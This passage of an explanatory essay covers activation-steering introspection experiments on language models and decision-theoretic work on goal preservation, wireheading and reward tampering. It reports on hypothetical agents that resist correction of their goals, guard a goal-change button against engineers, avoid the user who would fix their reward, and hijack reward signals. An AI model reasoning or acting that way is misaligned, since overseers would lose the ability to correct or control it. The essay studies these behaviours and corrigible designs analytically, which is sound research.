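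Patients on dopamine agonists might understate their problems for this reason, and some doctors have advised asking relatives as well. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026) tested this by having patients and their caregivers independently fill in the same two questionnaires. Overall, neither group gave consistently higher ratings. Patients scored themselves slightly higher than their caregivers did on one questionnaire's total, and higher on a combined measure of pointless repetitive activity and overuse of medication.

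This counts against systematic underreporting, but it doesn't mean that patients and caregivers agree. If five patients rate themselves four points higher than their caregivers do, and five others rate themselves four points lower, the average difference is zero even though no pair agrees. Earlier comparisons found only modest agreement. Caregivers' ratings can also be wrong, since a husband, for example, may not know about his wife's online betting.

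People may notice a new urge more easily than the loss of an old one. Apathy, a loss of motivation, is also common in Parkinson's. *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease* compared the ratings of 67 patients with those of their caregivers and concluded that patients with poorer executive function, which includes planning and self-control, might be unaware of their own apathy.

All these questionnaires ask what patients do and feel. A patient can accurately report her shopping without suspecting that her medication is responsible, and not suspecting the medication is one reason patients don't tell their doctors about the problem. Agreement between patients and caregivers therefore shows at most that patients can report the behaviour. It doesn't show whether they think their aims have changed.

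### Inserting a concept into a language model

With a language model, researchers can make a precise change and know exactly when they made it. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text passes through a series of layers, each of which holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, the model's activations. Researchers can record the activations while a model processes a request about bread and subtract those for other subjects. The difference, *v*, represents the concept of bread. They can then add a multiple of it to the activations *h* during an unrelated conversation:

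$$v_{\text{bread}}=a_{\text{bread}}-a_{\text{baseline}}\qquad\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number *α* sets the strength. This technique, known as activation steering, makes the model more likely to write about bread.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could detect such an insertion. His employer, the AI company Anthropic, had published the results in October 2025 as *Signs of introspection in large language models*. Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a success only if the model coherently answered yes, named the right concept, and answered yes before it used the word for that concept. Without the last condition, the model could have detected the insertion by reading its own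 output. In some trials it did, for example by writing "amphitheaters" where the word didn't fit, then stopping to report that something was odd.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, correctly reported an insertion in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength, and there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a correct report favours an insertion by at least about 7 to 1. A trial without a correct report lowers the probability of an insertion only slightly, for example from 50% to about 44%.

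Lindsey checked whether inserting a concept simply makes a model more inclined to answer yes. He inserted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tried the less leading question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. The proportion of yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the inserted concept. This second test is closer than the main experiment to the situation of an agent that nobody has warned about tampering.

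Whether the model reported an insertion also depended on the insertion's strength. The model often didn't report weak insertions, and strong ones produced what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the model fills its output with the concept instead of reporting it. For example, after an insertion of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles action corruption. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before that point, the model replied that it had meant to say the word and explained why. Some Claude models thus appear to compare their output with traces of an earlier intention, much as the recomputing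 agent compares the light on its cabinet with the choice it would have made. An engineer who can alter those traces can therefore make the model accept a word that somebody else wrote.

An inserted concept changes what the model tends to mention but doesn't reverse its goal, since the model still tries to answer the question. Lindsey's results are therefore about noticing and naming a change inside the network, and he stresses that failures were more common than successes.

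### Noticing without naming

In most of Lindsey's tests, a model succeeded only if it both noticed the insertion and named the inserted concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated noticing from naming in a much larger replication, with 821 concepts and two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored only coherent answers, including denials of any ability to introspect, and varied the layer where they inserted the concept.

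Qwen reported an insertion in 3.6% to 53.9% of these trials, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7% and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

When Qwen reported an insertion but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the inserted concept, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans". Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect only that something is unusual, and that correct names appear because the steering makes the models more likely to output the concept's name.

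They tested this by stopping the insertion just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but with insertions at middle and late layers Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often. The timing of its guesses fits the same explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, whereas correct ones took up to 43 words on average, as though the steering needed time to override "apple". They compare this to a theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation afterwards.

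Other researchers disagree about the content. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that after the steering stops, a model retains information that can be used to pick the inserted concept out of a list. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the steering leaves a trace but doubt that the models recognise it as an insertion. A trace in the Grue machine's memory cell would raise the same doubt, because the cell can hold −1 even if the program contains no belief about it.

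The replication also found false yes answers that Lindsey's controls had not shown. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an insertion as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the more reliable layers, with a strong insertion, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the more reliable layers, it answered yes more often to the genuine question, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the whole result, but a raw detection rate of 50% would overstate its ability to detect insertions.

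Lederman and Mahowald translated the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. In trials where the models answered no, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an insertion, but later layers suppressed it. An engineer who reads the activations may therefore detect tampering that the model doesn't report.

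Training seems to determine whether this ability appears. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used nearly the same test on other open models. Uzay Macar, one of its lead authors, reports modest detection rates and no false alarms across several versions of the prompt. Models trained only to predict text lacked the ability. It emerged when developers then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Lindsey likewise found no net detection in models without later training. Learning to predict text about brains, computers and introspection was evidently not enough to produce the ability.

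### Models that describe what training did to them

Other experiments changed something closer to a goal. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained models on examples of a particular kind of behaviour without describing it to them, and afterwards the models could often describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these set-ups with smaller changes to the network.

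In the first experiment, the training examples favoured risky gambles over safe payments. In the second, the models learned to write code with security holes. In the third, a model played a game in which it had to get its conversation partner to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?"

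They changed a single layer by adding a small adjustment to its weights *W*:

$$h=\left(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *r*, the rank of the adjustment, was 1, so *A* reduces the input to a single number and *B* is a fixed list of numbers added in proportion to that number. Even with this small change, the model's answers correctly described the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Adding one fixed list to the activations, as in Lindsey's experiments, gave similar rates (100%, 87%, 66% and 61%).

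The word game is most similar to the Grue agent's button, because the model has to steer a conversation over several turns towards an outcome it didn't seek before. The other two are more ambiguous, since a model that picks risky gambles may rank outcomes differently or may overestimate its chances, and a model that writes insecure code may just have become worse at programming.

The descriptions may also have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. A change that pushes a model towards risky options may also push it towards the word "risk". Lindsey discusses a similar case, in which stimulating a model to say "love" makes it answer that it is thinking about love. The answer is accurate, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word. Bozoukov and colleagues' success with a single fixed list makes this explanation more plausible for the one-word questions,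 though less so for questions that ask for a dictionary definition of the secret word.

Their results also suggest that the models had no general signal for "my behaviour has been changed". The list that produced accurate descriptions of risk-taking shared almost nothing with the one for insecure code, and applying either list to the other task gave accurate descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald found roughly the opposite pattern, in which models detected that something had changed but often couldn't say what. The two experiments don't contradict each other, since they used different models and very different changes. But they show that being able to detect a change doesn't guarantee being able to describe it, or the reverse.

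### Knowing that one's goals have changed

The table shows what each study measured. The figures in the language-model rows measure whether the model gave the right answer, regardless of how it reached that answer.

| Study | Noticing a change | Naming it | Knowing that goals had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues, patients on dopamine drugs | Not measured | Patients described their behaviour in interviews | Not measured |
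| Patient and caregiver questionnaires | Not measured directly | No consistent difference between the two groups | Not measured |
| Burns and Swerdlow's tumour patient | He thought nothing was wrong with him | He could describe his urges and knew the acts were wrong | No formal test; he accepted the tumour as the explanation after the scan |
| Lindsey, inserted concepts | About 20%, together with naming | About 20%, together with noticing | Not measured |
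| Lederman and Mahowald, inserted concepts (Qwen) | 3.6% to 53.9%, by layer | 1.3% to 13.9%, by layer | Not measured |
| Bozoukov and colleagues, trained behaviours | Not measured | 56% to 100% | Not measured |

The last column is nearly empty because knowing that a goal has changed requires comparing it with an earlier goal. Bozoukov and colleagues asked some questions about a model's present preferences. In another question, they told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it and asked in which direction, so the model didn't have to discover the change. In a harder test, researchers could give the model a mix of unlabeled choices from before and after the training and ask which ones it would make now and which it would have made before. They could also describe a planned change to a model's weights and ask what the model would pursue afterwards.

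People can sometimes make such a forecast. A patient who reads the DOMINION results before her first tablet can work out that her chance of a compulsive disorder may rise by about ten percentage points. She can do this without having felt the urge to gamble or trusting herself to notice it later. But she has to accept the similarity premise for her own case, which means believing that a drug that changed what other patients pursued could do the same to her.

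## What the agent does once it has the belief

A patient who believes that a tablet could make her gamble may refuse it, or take it and give her bank cards to her husband. She may also decide not to worry, because she'll enjoy gambling if she starts. Her belief is compatible with any of these responses. Similarly, the Grue agent may accept that pressing the button would change what it pursues and still do nothing about it. What it does depends on whether it uses the belief to predict its later actions, and on which goal function it uses to judge the results.

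### The argument for protecting one's goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the usual reason for expecting such an agent to guard the button. It argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still works towards it, so almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist attempts to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The Grue agent doesn't have to value its goal function for its own sake. It ranks 600 Grues above 400, so it guards the button for the same reason it guards the apparatus. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses goal preservation as a candidate "convergent" goal, one that helps an agent achieve a very wide range of other goals.

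The agent protects its goal only as a means to more Grues, so it will give up the goal when that leads to more of them. If somebody offers 250 Grues for pressing the button with 100 steps left, the agent should press it, because pressing leads to 650 Grues and refusing leads to 600. *Self-Aware Systems* also predicts that a defeated system will accept changes that preserve part of its goal if the alternative is destruction. Smashing the cabinet would leave 500 Grues, while an alteration that let the agent make Grues on half of its remaining steps would lead to 550, so the agent would accept the alteration. But without the offer, it would choose the sledgehammer over the button, because pressing the button would lead to only 400. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more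 willing to deal with it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because the goal is no longer its own. A reader commenting on the paper replied that this is a debate over words, and that the agents to worry about care about an outcome the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. The Grue agent cares in this way, because its program compares final counts when it chooses, and at that moment it ranks 400 below 600, whatever the agent would think of 400 afterwards.

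### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step. They compare three ways to calculate the value *Q* of an action *a* after a history *h*:

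$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)&=E\left[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)&=E\left[u_{t}(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)&=E\left[u_{t}(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *h′* is the history after the action and the next percept, *u_t* is the agent's current utility function, and *u_{t+1}* is the one it has just chosen. *π* is the policy the agent is evaluating, and *π_{t+1}* is the policy the altered agent will follow. *V* is the value of continuing from *h′*, calculated in the same way, and *γ* discounts later steps. A subscript *t* on *V* means every later step is also evaluated with the current utility function.

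For the button, we can ignore *γ* and look only at the final count, which the program multiplies by the number in the memory cell. There are again 500 Grues and 100 steps left.

The realistic agent predicts that pressing the button will make it output 0s, and it judges that result by its current goal. It compares 600 with 400 and leaves the button alone. If somebody else might press the button, the agent closes the lid.

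The ignorant agent also judges by its current goal but, like AIXI, it assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It expects 600 either way, so it is indifferent, and a bonus of one Grue would make it press the button. Everitt and colleagues point out that even an agent whose world model covers self-modification could plan this way.

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. After a press, the cell holds −1, so even the best result the agent could reach would score −400. It leaves the button alone, but only because of how this program represents the reversed goal. If a press instead made the program count the empty places in a room with space for 1,200 Grues, the altered agent would behave exactly the same. But 400 Grues would score 800, so the hedonistic agent would press the button.

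| Agent | Score for leaving the button alone | Score for pressing it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 600 | 400 | Guards the button |
| Ignorant | 600 | 600 | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic, if a press writes −1 | 600 | −400 | Guards the button |
| Hedonistic, if a press makes it count empty places | 600 | 800 | Presses the button |

The hedonistic agent would do better still by writing a larger number into the cell, or by replacing the calculation with a constant. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can always act optimally by switching to a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever. The program then has no reason to play well. At worst, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop.

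Every policy the realistic agent adopts is provably as good as its original policy by its original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so adopting that successor would lower its expected utility, and it rejects the change. Its next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at each later step. The agent may still change itself, for example into a faster program that makes the same choices.

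Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless to the agent's original goal only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. This holds even when the original goal is a mistake. If a factory error had set the cell to −1, a realistic agent would protect the −1 from engineers trying to correct it. The theorem also assumes that percepts don't depend on the changes the agent makes to itself, which excludes offers such as the 250 Grues. More importantly, it assumes the agent already knows which of its actions would modify it. The paper leaves open how an agent could learn this.

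### Agents that maximise a reward signal

AIXI adds up its rewards regardless of how they are computed. Suppose a reward-driven machine can predict its own later actions and receives 1 point for each Grue it makes and −1 for each one it destroys. The engineers install a "reward button" that swaps these two rewards. If someone pressed it, the machine could still earn 100 points in 100 steps by destroying Grues, so it has no reason to guard the button, even though the engineers would end up with 200 fewer Grues. The engineers also install a "program button", which makes the machine choose whatever it expects to bring the least reward. The machine guards this button because it would earn −100 points if someone pressed it.

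Such a machine can do even better by seizing the reward channel. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six places where an agent might interfere: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observations, the function that produces them, the agent's beliefs, and the procedure that updates them. Which of these the agent has an incentive to interfere with depends on how its reward is determined. For example, an agent gains nothing by faking its observations if its reward comes directly from the state of the world.

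They tested four of the six, leaving out the two that involve beliefs, in small simulated mazes with an approximation of AIXI. In one test, stepping on a blue tile replaced the reward with the largest number the software could safely store, about 10¹⁶. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes missed the tile, but with a long enough planning horizon they consistently used it. Because the simulation gave the agents a convenient tile, it shows what such agents prefer but not much about how easily they could find a similar opportunity in real hardware.

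If the reward is based on the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposed, the agent could still increase it by editing those beliefs. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes a room is tidy, and that edits this belief in its own memory. The Grue agent could likewise make itself believe there are a million Grues. But its current world model predicts that the edit would leave the actual number at 500. An agent that judges the future by its current goal and model therefore has no reason to make the edit, while an agent that wants its future goal function to output a high number does.

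Ring and Orseau argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that other agents besides reward-seekers would use the delusion box to rewrite their own observations. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly would use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would use it if faking success takes fewer steps than achieving it. In their paper, this goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay, so if success takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which won't use the box consistently because the box gives it no new information about the outside world.

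Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. In a simplified case, the program either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own observations to zero. The reward-seeking agent can use the box to get the maximum reward at every step, but only while its program is intact. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, and the equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. The result still fits the machine with two buttons, which protects the program that maximises reward, whether or not the rewards have anything to do with Grues.

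### Tracing the motive in a diagram

A causal diagram can show where a motive to tamper comes from and how a designer might remove it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw an arrow from each decision, state or reward function to whatever it affects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to increase, though such a chain doesn't guarantee a motive.

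For an ordinary reward maximiser, one chain runs from the agent's action to its later reward function and on to its later reward. To cut that chain, the agent at step *k* can judge every future state by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

*S* is the state of the world, *m* is the last step, and *Θ* is the setting of the reward function. In the Grue agent, *Θ* corresponds to the number in the memory cell. After this change, the agent gains nothing directly by altering the cell. But its action can still affect the number of Grues indirectly, by changing the later contents of the cell and therefore the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this indirect effect into account will preserve its goal, as the realistic agent does.

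A designer can cut the longer chain too, by having the agent plan as if its current goal would choose all its later actions. The ignorant agent also plans this way, but here the designer has chosen it so that the agent won't resist when somebody corrects its goal. Everitt and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether protecting the agent's reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. An agent that closes the lid is safe from a cat that walks across the button, but it also keeps the engineers out. Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its goal, while some variants of Sarsa may take them into account.

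They compare these designs in a grid where the intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and the agent can correct it by visiting the user. It can also change the reward for rocks or diamonds by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its current reward function and foresees the effects of changing it leaves the squares alone but avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. An agent that ignores those effects neither avoids the user nor touches the squares.

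Another design aims directly at what the user intends and treats the user's instructions as evidence of that intent. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as possible. A Grue machine built this way could accept a press if it believed the engineers wanted fewer Grues, and ignore a press by the cat. But it might also interrogate the engineers forcefully. If the designer gave it a wrong account of how people express their wishes, it could dismiss a genuine correction as a mistake.

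These predictions hold only if others don't respond to the agent's goal function itself and if changes to it reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, Everitt and colleagues note, an agent may change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction. A reaction has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. If engineers feel guilty and deliver 50 Grues after each press, a realistic Grue agent forecasts 450 Grues and still guards the button.

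### When another process edits the agent's desires

The reward maximiser discussed so far plans for reward, but many learning systems receive rewards without planning for them. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes such a system as a planner that acts on its desires and a "little demon", representing a simple learning rule, that edits them. If the planner has ten points of desire for an outcome but the outcome brings a reward of −5, the rule lowers the planner's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time. The whole system tends towards high reward, but the planner may want Grues or candy and have no interest in the reward signal.

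Byrnes also explains why a planner that learns about its reward signal may not start to want it. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward, and the reward soon stops being a surprise. When the child later learns which brain signals go with eating candy, the learning rule has no prediction error left to correct, so it doesn't attach a new desire to those signals. He thinks a desire for reward may still develop, but probably as one among many.

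This matters for the payment button, which reverses the reward for Grues. Suppose the planner's desire for a Grue is +1, and the learning rule closes half the gap between desire and reward each time. After the button is pressed, the desire falls to 0 when the machine makes its next Grue, and to −0.5 if it makes another. A planner that foresees this forecasts only a little over 400 Grues, so it has a reason to guard the button. A planner that wants reward has no such reason.

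Byrnes therefore expects the planner to sabotage the learning rule by default once it knows the rule exists. The planner could instead come to want the rule to keep editing its desires, which he regards as one form of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. People show both attitudes. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A reader commenting on the post agreed that the usual arguments about reward maximisers probably don't apply directly to such systems, but noted that they can apply to agents specifically designed to plan for reward.

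### Whether the agent would run the test itself

An agent that doesn't know what a switch does could flip it and find out. A made-up example, which comes from none of the works above, shows what this costs. The Grue agent finds a switch on its cabinet that has a 0.3 chance of permanently reversing its goal. With 100 steps left, the agent will add 100 Grues to the room if its goal stays intact and remove 100 if the switch reverses it. The expected result of flipping the switch is

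$$0.7\times100+0.3\times(-100)=40$$

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it adds 100 Grues, so the test loses 60 Grues in expectation. An agent with credence *c* that the switch affects its goal in this way estimates the loss as 60*c*. Its estimate is 60 if it is certain, 0.6 if its credence is 0.01, and zero if it lacks the hypothesis. If flipping the switch also releases one extra Grue, any agent with a credence below 1/60 will flip it, even though the true expected result is a net loss of 59. The agent that most needs the lesson therefore has the least reason, by its own estimate, to be careful, as with AIXI and the anvil. An ignorant planner makes the same mistake even if its credence is 1, because it doesn't use the belief when it predicts its own actions.

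If the switch is dangerous but the agent's goal happens to survive the test, the agent will also wrongly become more confident that the switch is safe, just as a deadly world looks safe to someone who has stayed alive by luck. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.5 that the switch is dangerous will lower it to about 0.14 after five flips without a reversal. If the switch does reverse the agent's goal, the agent may learn the truth, but it will use that knowledge to destroy Grues and protect its new goal.

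Even a test that gives perfect information may not be worth running. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will bump into the switch, and the agent must give up one Grue to cover it. An agent that knows the true risk expects to lose 6 Grues if it leaves the switch uncovered, so it covers the switch and is 5 Grues better off. That gain is far less than the 60 Grues it must give up to run the test.

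A temporary reversal would lose fewer Grues. If the engineers can restore the goal after five steps, a reversal results in 10 fewer Grues, because the agent destroys a Grue at each of those steps instead of making one. With a 0.3 chance of reversal, the expected loss is 3 Grues. But a realistic agent with a reversed goal would try to keep the engineers away from the switch, so they would need a way to restore the goal that the agent couldn't block.

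Testing the switch on copies avoids the risk to the agent's own goal. But an agent that gives the hypothesis zero probability doesn't expect any result to change its plans, so it won't give up even one Grue for such an experiment, and somebody else would have to run it.

An agent that already fears the switch can make the opposite mistake and avoid a safe action. Ring and Orseau describe an environment where one action leaves the agent's program intact and another deletes it for a single step. An agent that wants only to preserve its program stops trying the second action once it considers this environment likely enough, so it never finds out if the action later becomes safe. Similarly, a Grue agent that wrongly gives a fan switch a 0.3 chance of reversing its goal may avoid the switch for the rest of the run.

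Designers could make the agent occasionally try unfamiliar actions, but a realistic agent may remove that part of its program. Everitt and colleagues note that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's current estimates. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which an agent adopts a change because it better fits the evidence so far, but the change makes the set of policies the agent can reach too flexible for reliable learning. A Grue agent that can edit its own learning procedure might therefore give up its way of finding out that it was wrong about the switch.
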